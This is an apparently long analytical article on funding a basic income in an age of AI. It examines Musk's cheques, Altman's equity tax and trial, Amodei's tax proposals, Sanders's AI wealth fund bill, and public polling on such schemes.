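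| 10% | $2.3 trillion | $8,500 |
| 27% | $6.2 trillion | $23,000 |

Growth of 27% a year would raise output by 1,000% in ten years. Musk used the 1,000% figure as an illustration, and his forecast covers roughly ten years. If he is right about growth, new money could pay for a large and rising income, as he claims. But the US economy grew by only about 19% in 1942, its fastest year on record. Even at an extraordinary 10% growth, the payments would be about 7% of national income, and that share would not rise as the country got richer.

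These amounts are high estimates because they assume that the government issues all new money, while banks now create most of it when they make loans. The Treasury also cannot create money on its own, since Congress controls spending and the Federal Reserve controls the money supply. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk complained in March 2025 about government computers that "just send money out of nothing". Sixteen months later, he proposed creating money in a database to fund the cheques.

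Widerquist calls Musk's prediction possible but naive and wishful. He expects that a government paying a basic income every year would eventually have to tax wealthier people, so that they spend less and leave room for others to spend more.

### Land and other things robots cannot multiply

The equation describes average prices, which can stay the same even when individual prices change a lot. Suppose robots halve the price of a basket of goods from $1,000 to $500 a month, while rent for a flat in a popular city rises from $1,000 to $1,500. Someone who pays for both still spends $2,000 a month, so there is no inflation on average. But someone who spent $1,500 on a larger flat and $500 on goods would now pay $2,250 for rent and $250 for goods, or $500 more in total.

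The payments themselves could raise rents. If 120 households want 100 flats in one district and each receives an extra $1,000 a month, they can bid more for the same 100 flats, and part of the money goes to landlords. Builders can ease the shortage with taller buildings if the law allows, and people who no longer commute could move to cheaper places. A tax on land values, as the nineteenth-century economist Henry George proposed, could recover part of the landlords' gain.

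Musk told The Economist that robots would provide more goods and services, including housing, than anyone could consume. Robots could build houses cheaply, but they could not make more land in central London or Manhattan. International Business Times cited economists who thought energy demand and supply bottlenecks could raise prices in the near term.

### Who would pay

Even if the payments caused no inflation, they would give recipients a claim on goods that robots produce for their owners. In *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), The Economist's editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked whether this would require massive redistribution and much higher taxes on capital. Musk answered that the Treasury should just issue cheques. When she asked where the revenue would come from, he explained his theory of inflation.

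When she asked whether he should pay more tax, he said that he already paid a lot, would probably pay "many trillions" and was fine with that. He added that taxation, like money, would become somewhat irrelevant. The Economist's article on the interview, *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, says he suggested that large-scale redistribution of wealth might be needed. That is more than he said, since the word "redistribution" came from the interviewer.

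Musk estimated that a tax of about 45% on his stock options and another of about 45% when he dies would leave a quarter of his wealth. Two successive taxes of 45% would leave about 30%. His estimate also treats all his wealth like income from options. He owes no income tax on the rising value of shares he keeps, and under current law his heirs would owe none on gains made before his death.

Even if Musk paid trillions of dollars, the money would not fund a universal high income for long. Giving every adult $5,000 would cost more than $1.3 trillion, according to *Trump wants to send Americans money* (Barrow, Mascaro and Boak, 2026). If Musk paid $2 trillion over his lifetime, it would fund that payment every year for about 18 months. An income of $50,000 a year for each adult would cost about $13.5 trillion annually, or two-fifths of current US output, and his $2 trillion would cover less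 than two months of it.

He also said he had listed SpaceX on the stock market partly so the public could own some of it. The listing does not give a stake to people without savings, who would depend most on the cheques.

### Five ways to reconcile the two positions

Musk may think that generous payments have to wait for abundance. This fits his 2021 remark that a basic income would come later because the robot did not work yet, and it would make his cuts in 2025 consistent with cheques in 2035. But he told The Economist that money would not matter by 2036, so a high income would be useful mainly before then, during what he calls a "bumpy road". He has proposed no payment for those years. His April post also presented cheques as the answer to unemployment, which could come long before abundance. Widerquist argues that a modest basic income is already affordable. He and Jack Rossbach estimate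 that one large enough to end official poverty would have a net cost of 2.67% of national income, down from more than 9% half a century ago. The net cost leaves out money that people receive and then pay back in tax.

Another possibility is that Musk wants to replace agencies with cash payments, as Friedman did. In 2020 he wrote that giving people money was better than "the blunt tool of legislation, which creates self-serving special interests". He told The Economist that DOGE had wanted to send aid money directly to recipients in Africa instead of through consultants in Washington. In February 2025 he promised to raise with Trump a proposal to return a fifth of DOGE's savings to taxpayers. The plan's author expected $5,000 per household if DOGE saved $2 trillion. At that rate, the $215 billion DOGE eventually claimed to have saved would have yielded about $540, and no cheques went out.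 This explanation does not easily account for why Musk attacked Social Security, which already pays cash and spends only about 0.5% of its budget on administration, or why DOGE pressed for cuts at the agency that sends its payments.

His opposition to fraud and to recipients he considers undeserving explains more of what he said in 2025. He talked mostly about dead people, stolen identities and illegal immigrants, and said little against ordinary pensioners. In July 2026 he told The Economist that substantial welfare benefits create a powerful incentive to migrate. These views are compatible with supporting a payment to every citizen. But if benefits attract migrants, a high income would attract more than food stamps do, so Musk would need strict rules about who qualifies. Universal payments would also go to people he thinks undeserving, unless he means to exclude them.

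Public debt is the concern Musk has expressed most consistently. He told Kudlow that he did not want America to go bankrupt. In September 2025 he called the government "basically unfixable" and said "if AI and robots don't solve our national debt, we're toast", according to a transcript by The Singju Post (2025). He repeated the point that November in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025). This worry explains why he supported cuts, opposed the 2025 law and then put his hopes in growth.

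Musk hopes the United States can grow out of its debt, but he also forecasts falling prices, and deflation makes existing debt harder to repay, as Fortune (2026) noted. If output doubled while the money supply and its velocity stayed the same, prices would halve. National income in dollars would not change, and neither would tax revenue at the same rates, so a debt of $40 trillion would be as hard to repay as before. Funding Musk's proposed cheques with newly created money would raise incomes in dollars, which could help the country grow out of the debt. If the Treasury instead borrowed to send the cheques before output grew, they would add to the debt. Someone worried about debt could also ask for higher taxes on the rich, but Musk has emphasised spending cuts and growth.

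The least charitable explanation is that the promise requires nothing of him now, since he has attached no amount, tax or bill to it. He spent heavily on Republican campaigns in 2026, although the party had cut Medicaid the year before. The promise also suits his businesses, because people may be less hostile to robots they expect to make them rich. But he began predicting a basic income in 2016, when he had no robots to sell, which suggests he believes it.

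Even if Musk sincerely believes in his proposal, the payments may not come. The economist Ioana Marinescu fears that people who profit from AI will later ask why they should pay for everyone else's problems (Rogelberg, 2026, *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional*). She notes that nobody yet knows exactly who will win and lose, which makes this a good time to agree on terms. Musk could do so by supporting automatic payments like those Alex Bores has proposed, or by pledging shares to fund them.

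In September 2026, Musk promised at the White House that everyone would have better medical care than he has. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*, a reporter called out, "Not if they haven't got a job." Musk replied that jobs have always changed. About 26.7 million Americans had gone without health insurance throughout the previous year.

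## Sam Altman and Dario Amodei on cash payments, public ownership and taxing AI

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have been more specific than Elon Musk, another head of an AI company, who has promised large federal cheques without naming a tax to fund them. In 2021, Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a yearly tax on companies and land. He has since moved towards public ownership of AI. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants more progressive taxation, and income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour.

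### Altman's trial of cash payments

In January 2016 Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, advertised for someone to run a study of basic income. He expected technology to eliminate many jobs and create enough wealth to pay for a national scheme. The project later became OpenResearch, a separate nonprofit, and Altman gave about $14 million of the $60 million it raised.

OpenResearch recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois with low or modest household incomes. From late 2020 it paid 1,000 of them, chosen at random, $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions. The other 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), by Eva Vivalt, David Broockman and colleagues, reported the effects on work. Broockman had also surveyed the technology founders.

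| Outcome | Effect of the larger payment |
| --- | --- |
| Share of people working or looking for work | 2 percentage points lower |
| Hours worked | 1.3 to 1.4 fewer a week |
| Own income, without the payments | About $1,500 a year lower |
| Quality of jobs | No improvement |
| Education and training | No clear change overall |

The lost hours add up to about nine working days a year, and recipients' partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Recipients still gained $9,900 a year before counting their partners' lost pay, because they got $11,400 more in payments than the comparison group and earned $1,500 less. The results disappointed people who had hoped that cash would let workers hold out for better jobs or retrain. They also give little support to Marc Andreessen's fear that a basic income would turn people into "zoo animals".

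Sarah Miller and colleagues found in *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024) that recipients' stress and access to food improved at first, but these gains faded. Recipients used more medical care, but their physical health did not improve, even on blood tests. In other papers, the team found that recipients spent about $300 more a month but did not clearly become wealthier, and that the money hardly changed their political views.

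A trial like this cannot show what a permanent payment to everyone would do to wages, rents or taxes. It also took place in an economy with plenty of jobs, while Altman wanted a basic income for an economy with few.

### A tax paid in company shares

In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman argued that AI would shift power from labour to capital, and that governments should therefore tax capital instead of labour. Each year, large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and private landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in cash. An "American Equity Fund" would distribute the shares and cash equally among adults.

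Altman put the value of American companies at $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double in ten years and that the tax itself would lower their value by 15%. The yearly payment would then be:

2.5% × 85% × ($100 trillion + $60 trillion) ÷ 250 million adults = $13,600

Altman rounded this to $13,500. If values did not grow, the same formula would give $6,800. Both figures are somewhat too high because he counted all companies but meant to tax only the larger ones.

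Founders and investors would not need cash to pay the tax on companies, unlike a tax on unsold gains. A founder with 10% of a company would own less of it each year, and about 7.8% after ten years. The land tax, unlike Musk's cheques, would also recover some of the gains that landlords make when everyone has more to spend.

### From cash to computing power and ownership

In May 2024 Altman wondered on a podcast whether the future might look more like "universal basic compute". Everyone would get a share of an advanced AI model's computing capacity, which they could use, sell or donate. The share would be a productive asset, but a poor substitute for cash for people who need to pay rent. If computing became 90% cheaper, a person's share could do as much work as before but would sell for a tenth of the price.

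In April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page policy paper proposing a state-owned public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. According to *OpenAI unveils New Deal blueprint for superintelligence*, the company also suggested levies on companies that replace workers with automated systems, and a shift from payroll taxes towards taxes on capital gains and company profits. Safety nets would expand automatically in a downturn, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). Altman called the paper a starting point, and OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

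Altman told The Atlantic in May 2026 that he no longer thought fixed cash payments alone would be enough, Knight reported. He now preferred a public wealth fund or basic compute, so that people would own part of what AI produces. His 2021 plan already gave people shares as well as cash, so this is a smaller change than it may seem.

### Amodei's argument to billionaires

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei predicted that AI could raise economic growth to 10–20% a year and displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He gave several reasons to doubt that displaced workers would find new jobs as easily as farm workers once did. AI can do many kinds of mental work at once, so a young person shut out of finance may find that AI has changed consulting and law too. AI companies also use training to fix their models' weaknesses, which removes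 the gaps that people would otherwise fill.

Amodei concluded that such a large problem needs progressive taxation, either of everyone with a high income or of AI companies in particular. He argued that extreme inequality morally justifies such a tax. He also made the pragmatic argument to billionaires that they will get a badly designed tax if they refuse to support a good one. He did not propose a rate. In the same essay, he dismissed "poorly designed wealth taxes" while a California union was campaigning for a one-time tax on billionaires.

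The pragmatic argument works only if a moderate tax satisfies the public, because a billionaire who expects voters to demand higher taxes later has a reason to oppose the first tax too.

### Why elites share wealth, and when they stop

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson modelled a similar bargain in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). In their model, a rich minority controls the government, and a poor majority can organise a revolt only at certain times. The rich can respond by using force, making payments or giving the majority the vote.

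Suppose a country's income is $100 a year, of which workers get $40 and the rich get $60. A revolt would destroy 40% of the economy and leave workers with the remaining $60 every year. To prevent it, the rich can transfer up to $30 to workers, raising their income to as much as $70. But the rich will pay only in years when a revolt is possible.

| When workers can revolt | Workers' average income if they accept payments | Income after a revolt | Workers' choice |
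| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four years in five | $64 | $60 | Accept |
| One year in five | $46 | $60 | Revolt |

If workers can rarely revolt, the rich would like to promise them $70 every year, but workers know that the payments would stop once the danger had passed. The rich can make the promise believable by giving workers the vote, and with it control over taxes. If workers then set a transfer of $25 a year, they have $65 and the rich keep $35, which is better for both than a revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson used the model to explain why Germany, which had a strong socialist movement, introduced social insurance before it became a full democracy. German workers were a constant threat, so the payments were believable without a transfer of power.

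In a 2015 paper, Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found some support for the theory in Britain, where places close to the farm workers' riots of 1830 were more likely to elect supporters of a wider franchise the following year. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage offer a different explanation in *Taxing the Rich* (2016), having found that governments raised taxes on the rich most during the world wars, when voters thought the wealthy should also sacrifice something if others had to fight. On that evidence, a sense of fairness may do more than fear to bring about high taxes.

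The United States is already a democracy, so Amodei's "mob" could be a majority of voters. But he also worries that democracy depends on ordinary people being economically necessary, and that they could lose their influence if they no longer are. In the model's terms, people without jobs cannot strike, and automated weapons would make it easier for whoever controls them to use force. Billionaires would then have less reason to share just as more people came to depend on them.

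A voluntary payment that begins now could therefore end when people need it most. This is a good reason to set up taxes or public ownership early, while workers still have bargaining power. Shares that citizens legally own would be harder to take away than a payment that Congress has to approve every year, although a future government could still change the law.

### Amodei's conditions for a basic income

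In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei backs long-term income support only if job losses are large and the demand for labour falls permanently. That support could take the form of a basic income, funded by "taxes on relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax". Until then, he prefers to slow job losses and help people find other work.

Anthropic (2026) published an economic policy framework alongside the essay, with proposals for three levels of disruption.

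| Unemployment | Main proposals |
| --- | --- |
| About 5% | Investment accounts for everyone, wage insurance, training, tax credits for firms that retrain and keep staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, help for hard-hit industries, monthly payments to people whose benefits run out |
| "Unprecedented" | Possibly a basic income, public wealth funds and shares in companies, with new taxes |

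Fortune (2026) reported that the unemployment rate was 4.3% at the time. Wage insurance helps people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. If someone's salary fell from $80,000 to $50,000, a scheme that covered half the gap would pay $15,000 a year for a limited time. Anthropic notes that such a scheme paid for itself in an American study, but that results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. The monthly payments in the middle tier would help someone like the laid-off Amazon worker in Queens.

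Anthropic wants the investment accounts to start immediately, because they need years to grow, and suggests funding them partly with shares in AI companies. An early start avoids a weakness in Amodei's conditions for a basic income. Nobody can tell whether a fall in demand for labour is permanent until it has lasted a long time, and neither he nor Anthropic says what level of unemployment would count as "unprecedented". Alex Bores's plan for payments that begin automatically at set thresholds would leave less to argue about in a crisis.

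Amodei expects fast growth to make support affordable. Paying 270 million adults $12,000 a year would cost $3.2 trillion, or about 10% of current US output. If the economy grew by 10% a year for ten years, the same payment would cost less than 4% of output. The computer scientist Aran Nayebi reached a similar conclusion with a different model in 2025. He calculated how productive AI would have to be for the government's share of its profits to fund a basic income worth 11% of output, even if no new jobs appeared. AI would have to be five to six times as productive as existing automation if that share stayed at about 15%, but only three times as productive if the share rose to about a third.

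But growth pays for a basic income only if the government can tax it, and a capital gains tax would miss rising share prices until owners sold. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) described an alternative from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood. As long as people are the main customers, the government could tax tokens, the small units of text that AI models produce and companies charge for. If AI systems came to use most of the economy's resources, the government could tax computing hardware instead. Anthropic wrote that such taxes deserve serious study even though they would reduce its profits.

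### Sanders's bill for half of the industry

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, thinks the public should own much more of the industry. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June 2026, would take half the shares of every AI company with more than $200 million a year in AI sales. He argues that companies built AI from "our collective intelligence", meaning books, art, code and conversations they mostly did not pay for (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*).

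The bill covers AI models, data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics, according to Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. A company like Google would have to split off its AI business within 90 days. The Treasury would own the fund, but seven commissioners would manage it and use its votes to block decisions they considered harmful, including some that would cause large job losses. According to a summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the president would choose the commissioners from a list supplied by Congress, with at most four from any one party.

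Altman asked to meet Sanders and told him that the public should own part of AI companies, but that he could not support a 50% stake, according to *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* (Munis, 2026). The tax Altman proposed in 2021, at 2.5% a year, would have taken half of a company's original shares in about 27 years, though it would have given them to individual citizens rather than to a commission with voting power.

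The bill's summary quotes OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk under the heading "Support for this Bill", but none of the quotations is about the bill. Anthropic's words come from its 2025 post, in which the company said the ideas it listed were not necessarily its own positions.

President Trump liked the general idea, telling reporters that month that the public could become "a partner" in AI companies, as quoted in Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the new federal investment accounts for children. The administration already held stakes in about 20 companies, by the Cato Institute's count. But David Sacks opposed Sanders's bill, and Republicans controlled Congress.

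OpenAI then discussed giving the government 5% of its shares. Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to contribute the same proportion to a fund modelled on Alaska's oil fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. A person familiar with the talks called them very preliminary in early July, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic was not taking part in the plan for government stakes.

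### What the funds would pay each adult

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, estimates that a 5% yearly payout would be worth more than $1,000 to everyone in America. The calculation is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. The table applies the same 5% rate to other funds and divides the money among 270 million adults. The last row uses a scenario from Amodei's January essay, in which AI, chip and related companies are worth about $30 trillion.

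| Fund | Value | Yearly payout | Per adult |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $8 |
| 5% of all companies in Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | $35 billion | $130 |
| 50% of the same companies | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,300 |
| 50% of companies worth $30 trillion | $15 trillion | $750 billion | $2,800 |

The value of the OpenAI stake comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). At that value, Altman's proposal would pay each adult between about $8 and $130 a year, depending on how many companies joined. Even Sanders's fund would have to grow about ninefold to pay the $12,000 a year given in the OpenResearch trial.

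Sanders's first payments would probably be much smaller than $1,300, because the fund could not sell its shares and would have to rely on company dividends. To give the fund $350 billion, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends, since half would go to private shareholders. If they instead paid out 1% of their market value, which is roughly typical of large American companies, the fund would receive $70 billion, or $260 per adult. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies were not yet profitable.

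His office also argued that companies, not the government, would bear the losses if share prices fell. The public would lose no money it had invested, but its payments would shrink. The commission's votes could also lower share prices, because investors pay less for a company if someone else can block its most profitable decisions.

### Who controls the technology

Ava Liu, a critic of basic income as an answer to AI, objects that payments do not change who controls the technology. People might receive a monthly cheque while a few companies still decided what to build and which jobs to replace.

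Cash gives people some power, because someone with a guaranteed income can refuse a bad job. But it gives them no say over AI companies, so Liu's objection applies to Altman's early plans and to Musk's. It applies less to Sanders's bill, which uses share ownership mainly to gain control. Sanders told reporters he wanted to go further than Altman by giving the public the ability to "say no".

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute argues that a government that owns part of an AI company cannot regulate it neutrally, because it also buys from the company, taxes it and may have to prosecute it. A government with shares in OpenAI, for example, would lose money by delaying one of its models, and OpenAI's offer became public days after Washington had delayed one. DeHaven also notes that Alaska and Norway built their funds from oil that the state already owned or controlled, not from shares taken from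 private companies.

Governments could reduce the conflict by holding non-voting shares or by putting shares into citizens' accounts. But then the public would again have no control over the technology. Regulation can provide some control without ownership, and Amodei proposes giving the government power to block dangerous AI models. He does not think either companies or governments can safely have sole control of powerful AI.

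### Whether payments change the incentive to automate

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), an economic model of competing firms, describes a different problem. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving, but the worker's lost spending hurts every firm that sold to them. Suppose one of ten firms saves $10,000 by replacing a worker. The worker then spends less, reducing each firm's profit by $2,000. The firm that automated is $8,000 better off, while the other nine lose $18,000 in total. Every firm faces the same choice, so they all automate and end up worse off.

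A basic income doesn't change this choice. It gives people money to spend whether or not a particular firm automates, so the firm still gains $8,000 by replacing the worker. A tax of $18,000 on each replaced job, equal to the harm to other firms, would turn that gain into a loss of $10,000. The paper therefore recommends a tax on automation and finds that neither a basic income nor a tax on capital income would solve the problem.

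Supporters of a basic income can reply that they want to protect people who lose their jobs, not to prevent automation. The model also assumes that displaced workers do not quickly find other work. If they do, most of their spending returns, and a tax would discourage useful machines. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), by João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, presents a model in which a robot tax makes sense only while workers who trained for routine jobs are still in the workforce, since younger people can choose other occupations.

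Both companies have proposed measures that would affect the incentive to automate. OpenAI suggested levies on automated labour, and Anthropic suggested tax credits for firms that keep their staff. If unemployment reached about 10% and the economy could not adapt, Anthropic would also support rules on the pace of job losses. It wants these rules to apply to all firms because a firm that slows down alone loses business to its rivals, which is the same trap as in the model.

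### Tying citizens to AI profits

Futurism, a technology news site, objected that OpenAI's fund would tie the public's welfare to the industry's booms and busts. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that people who receive AI dividends would have a reason to oppose rules that reduce AI profits. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* adds that the government would be more likely to bail out a company it partly owned. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, but a future Congress could find the money elsewhere.

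The best reply to Futurism is that AI shares could work as insurance. If AI replaces many workers and its owners become very rich, the fund grows when people most need it. If AI disappoints, the fund shrinks, but most people keep their jobs. The insurance fails if AI replaces workers while competition keeps AI companies' profits low. The gains would go to customers and to other firms that use AI, and a fund that owned only AI companies would miss them. A fund that held shares in the whole economy, like the one Altman proposed in 2021, would protect people better in that case.

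### What the companies have funded and lobbied for

Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported that critics called OpenAI's ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argued that readers should be wary of the company's self-interest but take OpenAI's paper seriously, because governments had produced nothing as comprehensive.

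OpenAI's record on sharing its wealth is mixed. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap in 2025, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the company. That stake is larger than the 5% OpenAI discussed giving the public, but the foundation decides how to use it. According to Axios, the foundation committed $250 million in May 2026 to helping workers and communities and to testing ways to share AI's gains. OpenAI itself offered research grants of up to $100,000 for work on its policy ideas.

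OpenAI has also asked for lower taxes on its own industry. In October 2025 it urged the Trump administration to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, the political committee that Andreessen and Ben Horowitz also fund. One of the committee's first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety law in New York and later proposed the automatic payments.

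Anthropic has spent more on research and charity than on campaigning for redistribution. It pledged $200 million for research on AI's economic effects and $150 million for a fellowship programme that places coaches with nonprofits (Gamboa, 2026, *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*). Together, these pledges are less than 0.04% of the company's value. Its founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, a much larger commitment. If they do, they will give up more than most taxes would take, though they will choose who benefits.

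Anthropic's political work has concentrated on safety. It supported state laws that require AI companies to disclose their safety practices, and gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation. In June 2026 it published a legislative proposal on testing AI models, but only a policy framework on jobs. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have campaigned for a specific bill that would tax it to fund a basic income or a public fund. OpenAI's talks about a 5% stake are the closest either has come.

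Even so, public proposals can work against the people who make them. Sanders has already used both companies' statements to argue for taking half their shares, and executives who have warned of mass unemployment will find it harder to oppose every tax meant to address it.

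## What the public thinks of basic income

Elon Musk's cheques, Sam Altman's public fund and Bernie Sanders's half share of the AI industry would all need support from politicians, and so from voters. Swiss voters rejected a basic income in 2016, and voters in Hamburg turned down even a trial in 2025. American polls are harder to interpret. In 2026, one found that only 17% preferred direct payments as the answer to job losses from AI, while another found that 59% backed a universal basic income.

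### The Swiss and Hamburg votes

| | Switzerland, June 2016 | Hamburg, October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal | A permanent basic income for everyone | A three-year trial with 2,000 residents |
| Estimated cost | 208 billion francs a year, before savings | About €50 million in total |
| In favour | 23.1% | 37.4% |
| Against | 76.9% | 62.6% |
| Turnout | 47% | 44% |

The Swiss proposal would have added to the constitution a basic income high enough for everyone to live in dignity and take part in public life, but it left the amount and the funding to parliament. Campaigners suggested 2,500 francs a month for each adult and 625 for each child. They argued that a secure income would free people to study, care for relatives or start a business. They also argued that machines were taking over paid work, and some of them marched through Zurich dressed as robots.

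The government opposed the plan and published its own calculation of how to pay for it. About 128 billion francs would come from wages, because the state would keep the first 2,500 francs a month that each person earned. Another 55 billion would come from benefits that the basic income replaced. The remaining 25 billion, slightly more than the revenue from value-added tax at the time, would have to come from new taxes or spending cuts.

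This version had, in terms of Milton Friedman's formula, a guarantee of 2,500 francs and a withdrawal rate of 100% up to that amount. A part-time worker who earned 2,000 francs a month would have had 2,500 with or without the job, so the government warned that many low earners would stop working. Campaigners had not committed to this way of funding the scheme, but their text named no other, so opponents could choose which version to attack. Every canton voted no. Support was highest in Basel-Stadt, where 36% voted yes.

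The Hamburg campaigners asked only that the city pay 2,000 residents a basic income for three years and study the effects. Opponents, including the Social Democrats who lead the city government, thought this a poor use of public money because a city could not introduce a basic income on its own. They could also point to a private German trial that had just ended, in which 122 people received €1,200 a month for three years and kept working about as much as before. Supporters replied that this trial had covered only people who lived alone, and that a larger public one would show more.

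Cost alone is unlikely to explain why the Hamburg trial lost by 25 points, though some supporters of basic income could have voted against the trial as a waste of money. It would have cost less than 0.1% of the city's budget each year, and Hamburg usually votes for the left.

### European polls

In the year of the Swiss vote, interviewers for the European Social Survey, a large academic poll, asked people in 23 countries about basic income. They described a monthly payment that would cover essential living costs, replace many other benefits and go to everyone, whether or not they worked. People would keep any money they earned, and taxes would pay for the scheme.

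About 80% of Lithuanians were in favour of a basic income, compared with roughly half of people in Britain, slightly fewer in Germany and about a third in Norway and Switzerland. Femke Roosma and Wim van Oorschot, who analysed the survey answers, found more support in poorer countries with weaker welfare states. Norwegians already had generous benefits that a basic income might replace, whereas many Lithuanians had few such benefits to lose. Within countries, younger people, people on low incomes and people on the left were more supportive.

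In Switzerland, support in the survey was more than ten percentage points higher than the share who had voted yes. Voters may differ from survey respondents, and the months of argument about cost before the vote may also have lowered support.

British polls since then have found more people for a basic income than against it. Van der Merwe (2022) reported that 48% supported one. Conservative voters opposed it by 43% to 35%, but supporters outnumbered opponents in every age group under 65. In Spain, unusually, older people were the most supportive. YouGov's *What do Britons think of universal basic income in 2024?* (2024) found 46% in favour and 33% against. Support was highest among Labour voters, at 61%, compared with 31% among voters for the right-wing party Reform UK.

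*Nice idea that people would vote for* (Johnson, Nettle and Johnson, 2026) argues that politicians underestimate public support for basic income. In five studies with 2,135 people, average support was between 69 and 75 on a 100-point scale, and the main reason was the hope of reducing poverty. The studies looked especially at young people and at former Labour strongholds in northern England and the Midlands, where politicians expect more scepticism. These scores measure how warmly people feel about a proposal, not the percentage who would vote for it, and people can feel warmly about several proposals that compete for the same money.

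Prospect's *How progressive is the British public?* (2025) objected to a set of favourable British results, arguing that a basic income is very popular only if nobody mentions how to pay for it. Similarly, Finland's social insurance agency found in 2015 that 69% of Finns liked the idea, but far fewer accepted it once interviewers named the flat tax rates it would need.

### American polls

Two American polls from before the current AI boom already gave different results. The Washington Examiner's *Just 26% of American voters support a universal basic income* reported on an NPR/Marist survey from 2019, when Andrew Yang was running for president on a promise of $1,000 a month. In August 2020 the Pew Research Center asked about the same amount and found 45% in favour and 54% against. Two-thirds of adults under 30 supported it, while nearly three-quarters of people over 65 opposed it. Between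 the two polls, most Americans received a pandemic cheque from the government, which may have made the idea seem less strange.

More recent polls differ even more. AP-NORC (2025), a joint project of the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed a random sample of 1,121 adults. Blue Rose Research, which published *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), is a polling firm that works for Democrats. Data for Progress is a progressive think tank, and Verasight, which published *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), is a commercial survey company.

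| Poll | What people could choose | Share in favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AP-NORC, August 2025 | Regular cash for everyone without conditions, with a neutral answer allowed | 23% |
| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | Direct income support, as an alternative to new jobs | 17% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | A dividend for all from taxes on AI companies and data centres, on a list of requests | 40% |
| Data for Progress, July 2026 | A UBI funded by a tax on AI companies | 59% |

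### Why the figures differ

Some of the gap comes from the polls' response options. In the AP-NORC poll, 46% opposed a basic income and 29% neither favoured nor opposed it. Among people who took a side, a third were in favour, which is closer to Pew's 45%. In Verasight's June poll, people could pick more than one option, so the 60% who did not pick the dividend did not necessarily oppose it. The dividend was the most popular option, just ahead of free retraining at 37%, and 9% wanted the government to do nothing.

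Support also depends on who pays. Verasight's *A jobs guarantee funded by high-income taxes has broad support* (2026) described a programme in which the government promises work to anyone who needs it. Support was 65% when taxes on high incomes would fund it, and 75% among a separate group told that the same programme would be funded by taxes on incomes over $1 million. Data for Progress tied the UBI to a tax on AI companies, which is popular in its own right, while AP-NORC named no source of funding.

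The Data for Progress poll is most useful for comparing policies, because it attached the same tax to each. A UBI had 59% support, expanded unemployment insurance 70%, and job training and job creation 74% each. A UBI funded by a popular tax can win a majority and still be the least popular use of the money. Scott Santens, a basic income campaigner, replied that a UBI was the only option that would also help people who keep their jobs but earn less.

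Support for cash falls much further when people are asked to choose between policies. In the Blue Rose poll, 54% wanted the government to prioritize creating well-paid jobs for people who lose work to AI, and 15% wanted it to stay out altogether. Even among Kamala Harris's voters, only 21% put direct payments first. In 1968, Gallup also found that people preferred guaranteed work to a guaranteed income.

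*What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) tested 79 economic policies by giving respondents a very short argument for and against each one. They then had to choose a side, with no undecided option. The poll comes from the Center for Shared AI Prosperity (CSAIP), which works with Blue Rose and wants the gains from AI to reach everyone. Even after respondents read the opposing arguments, 61 policies had more supporters than opponents, and 12 had net support of at least +40. Policies on work and training did significantly better than those on income support, taxes or ownership.

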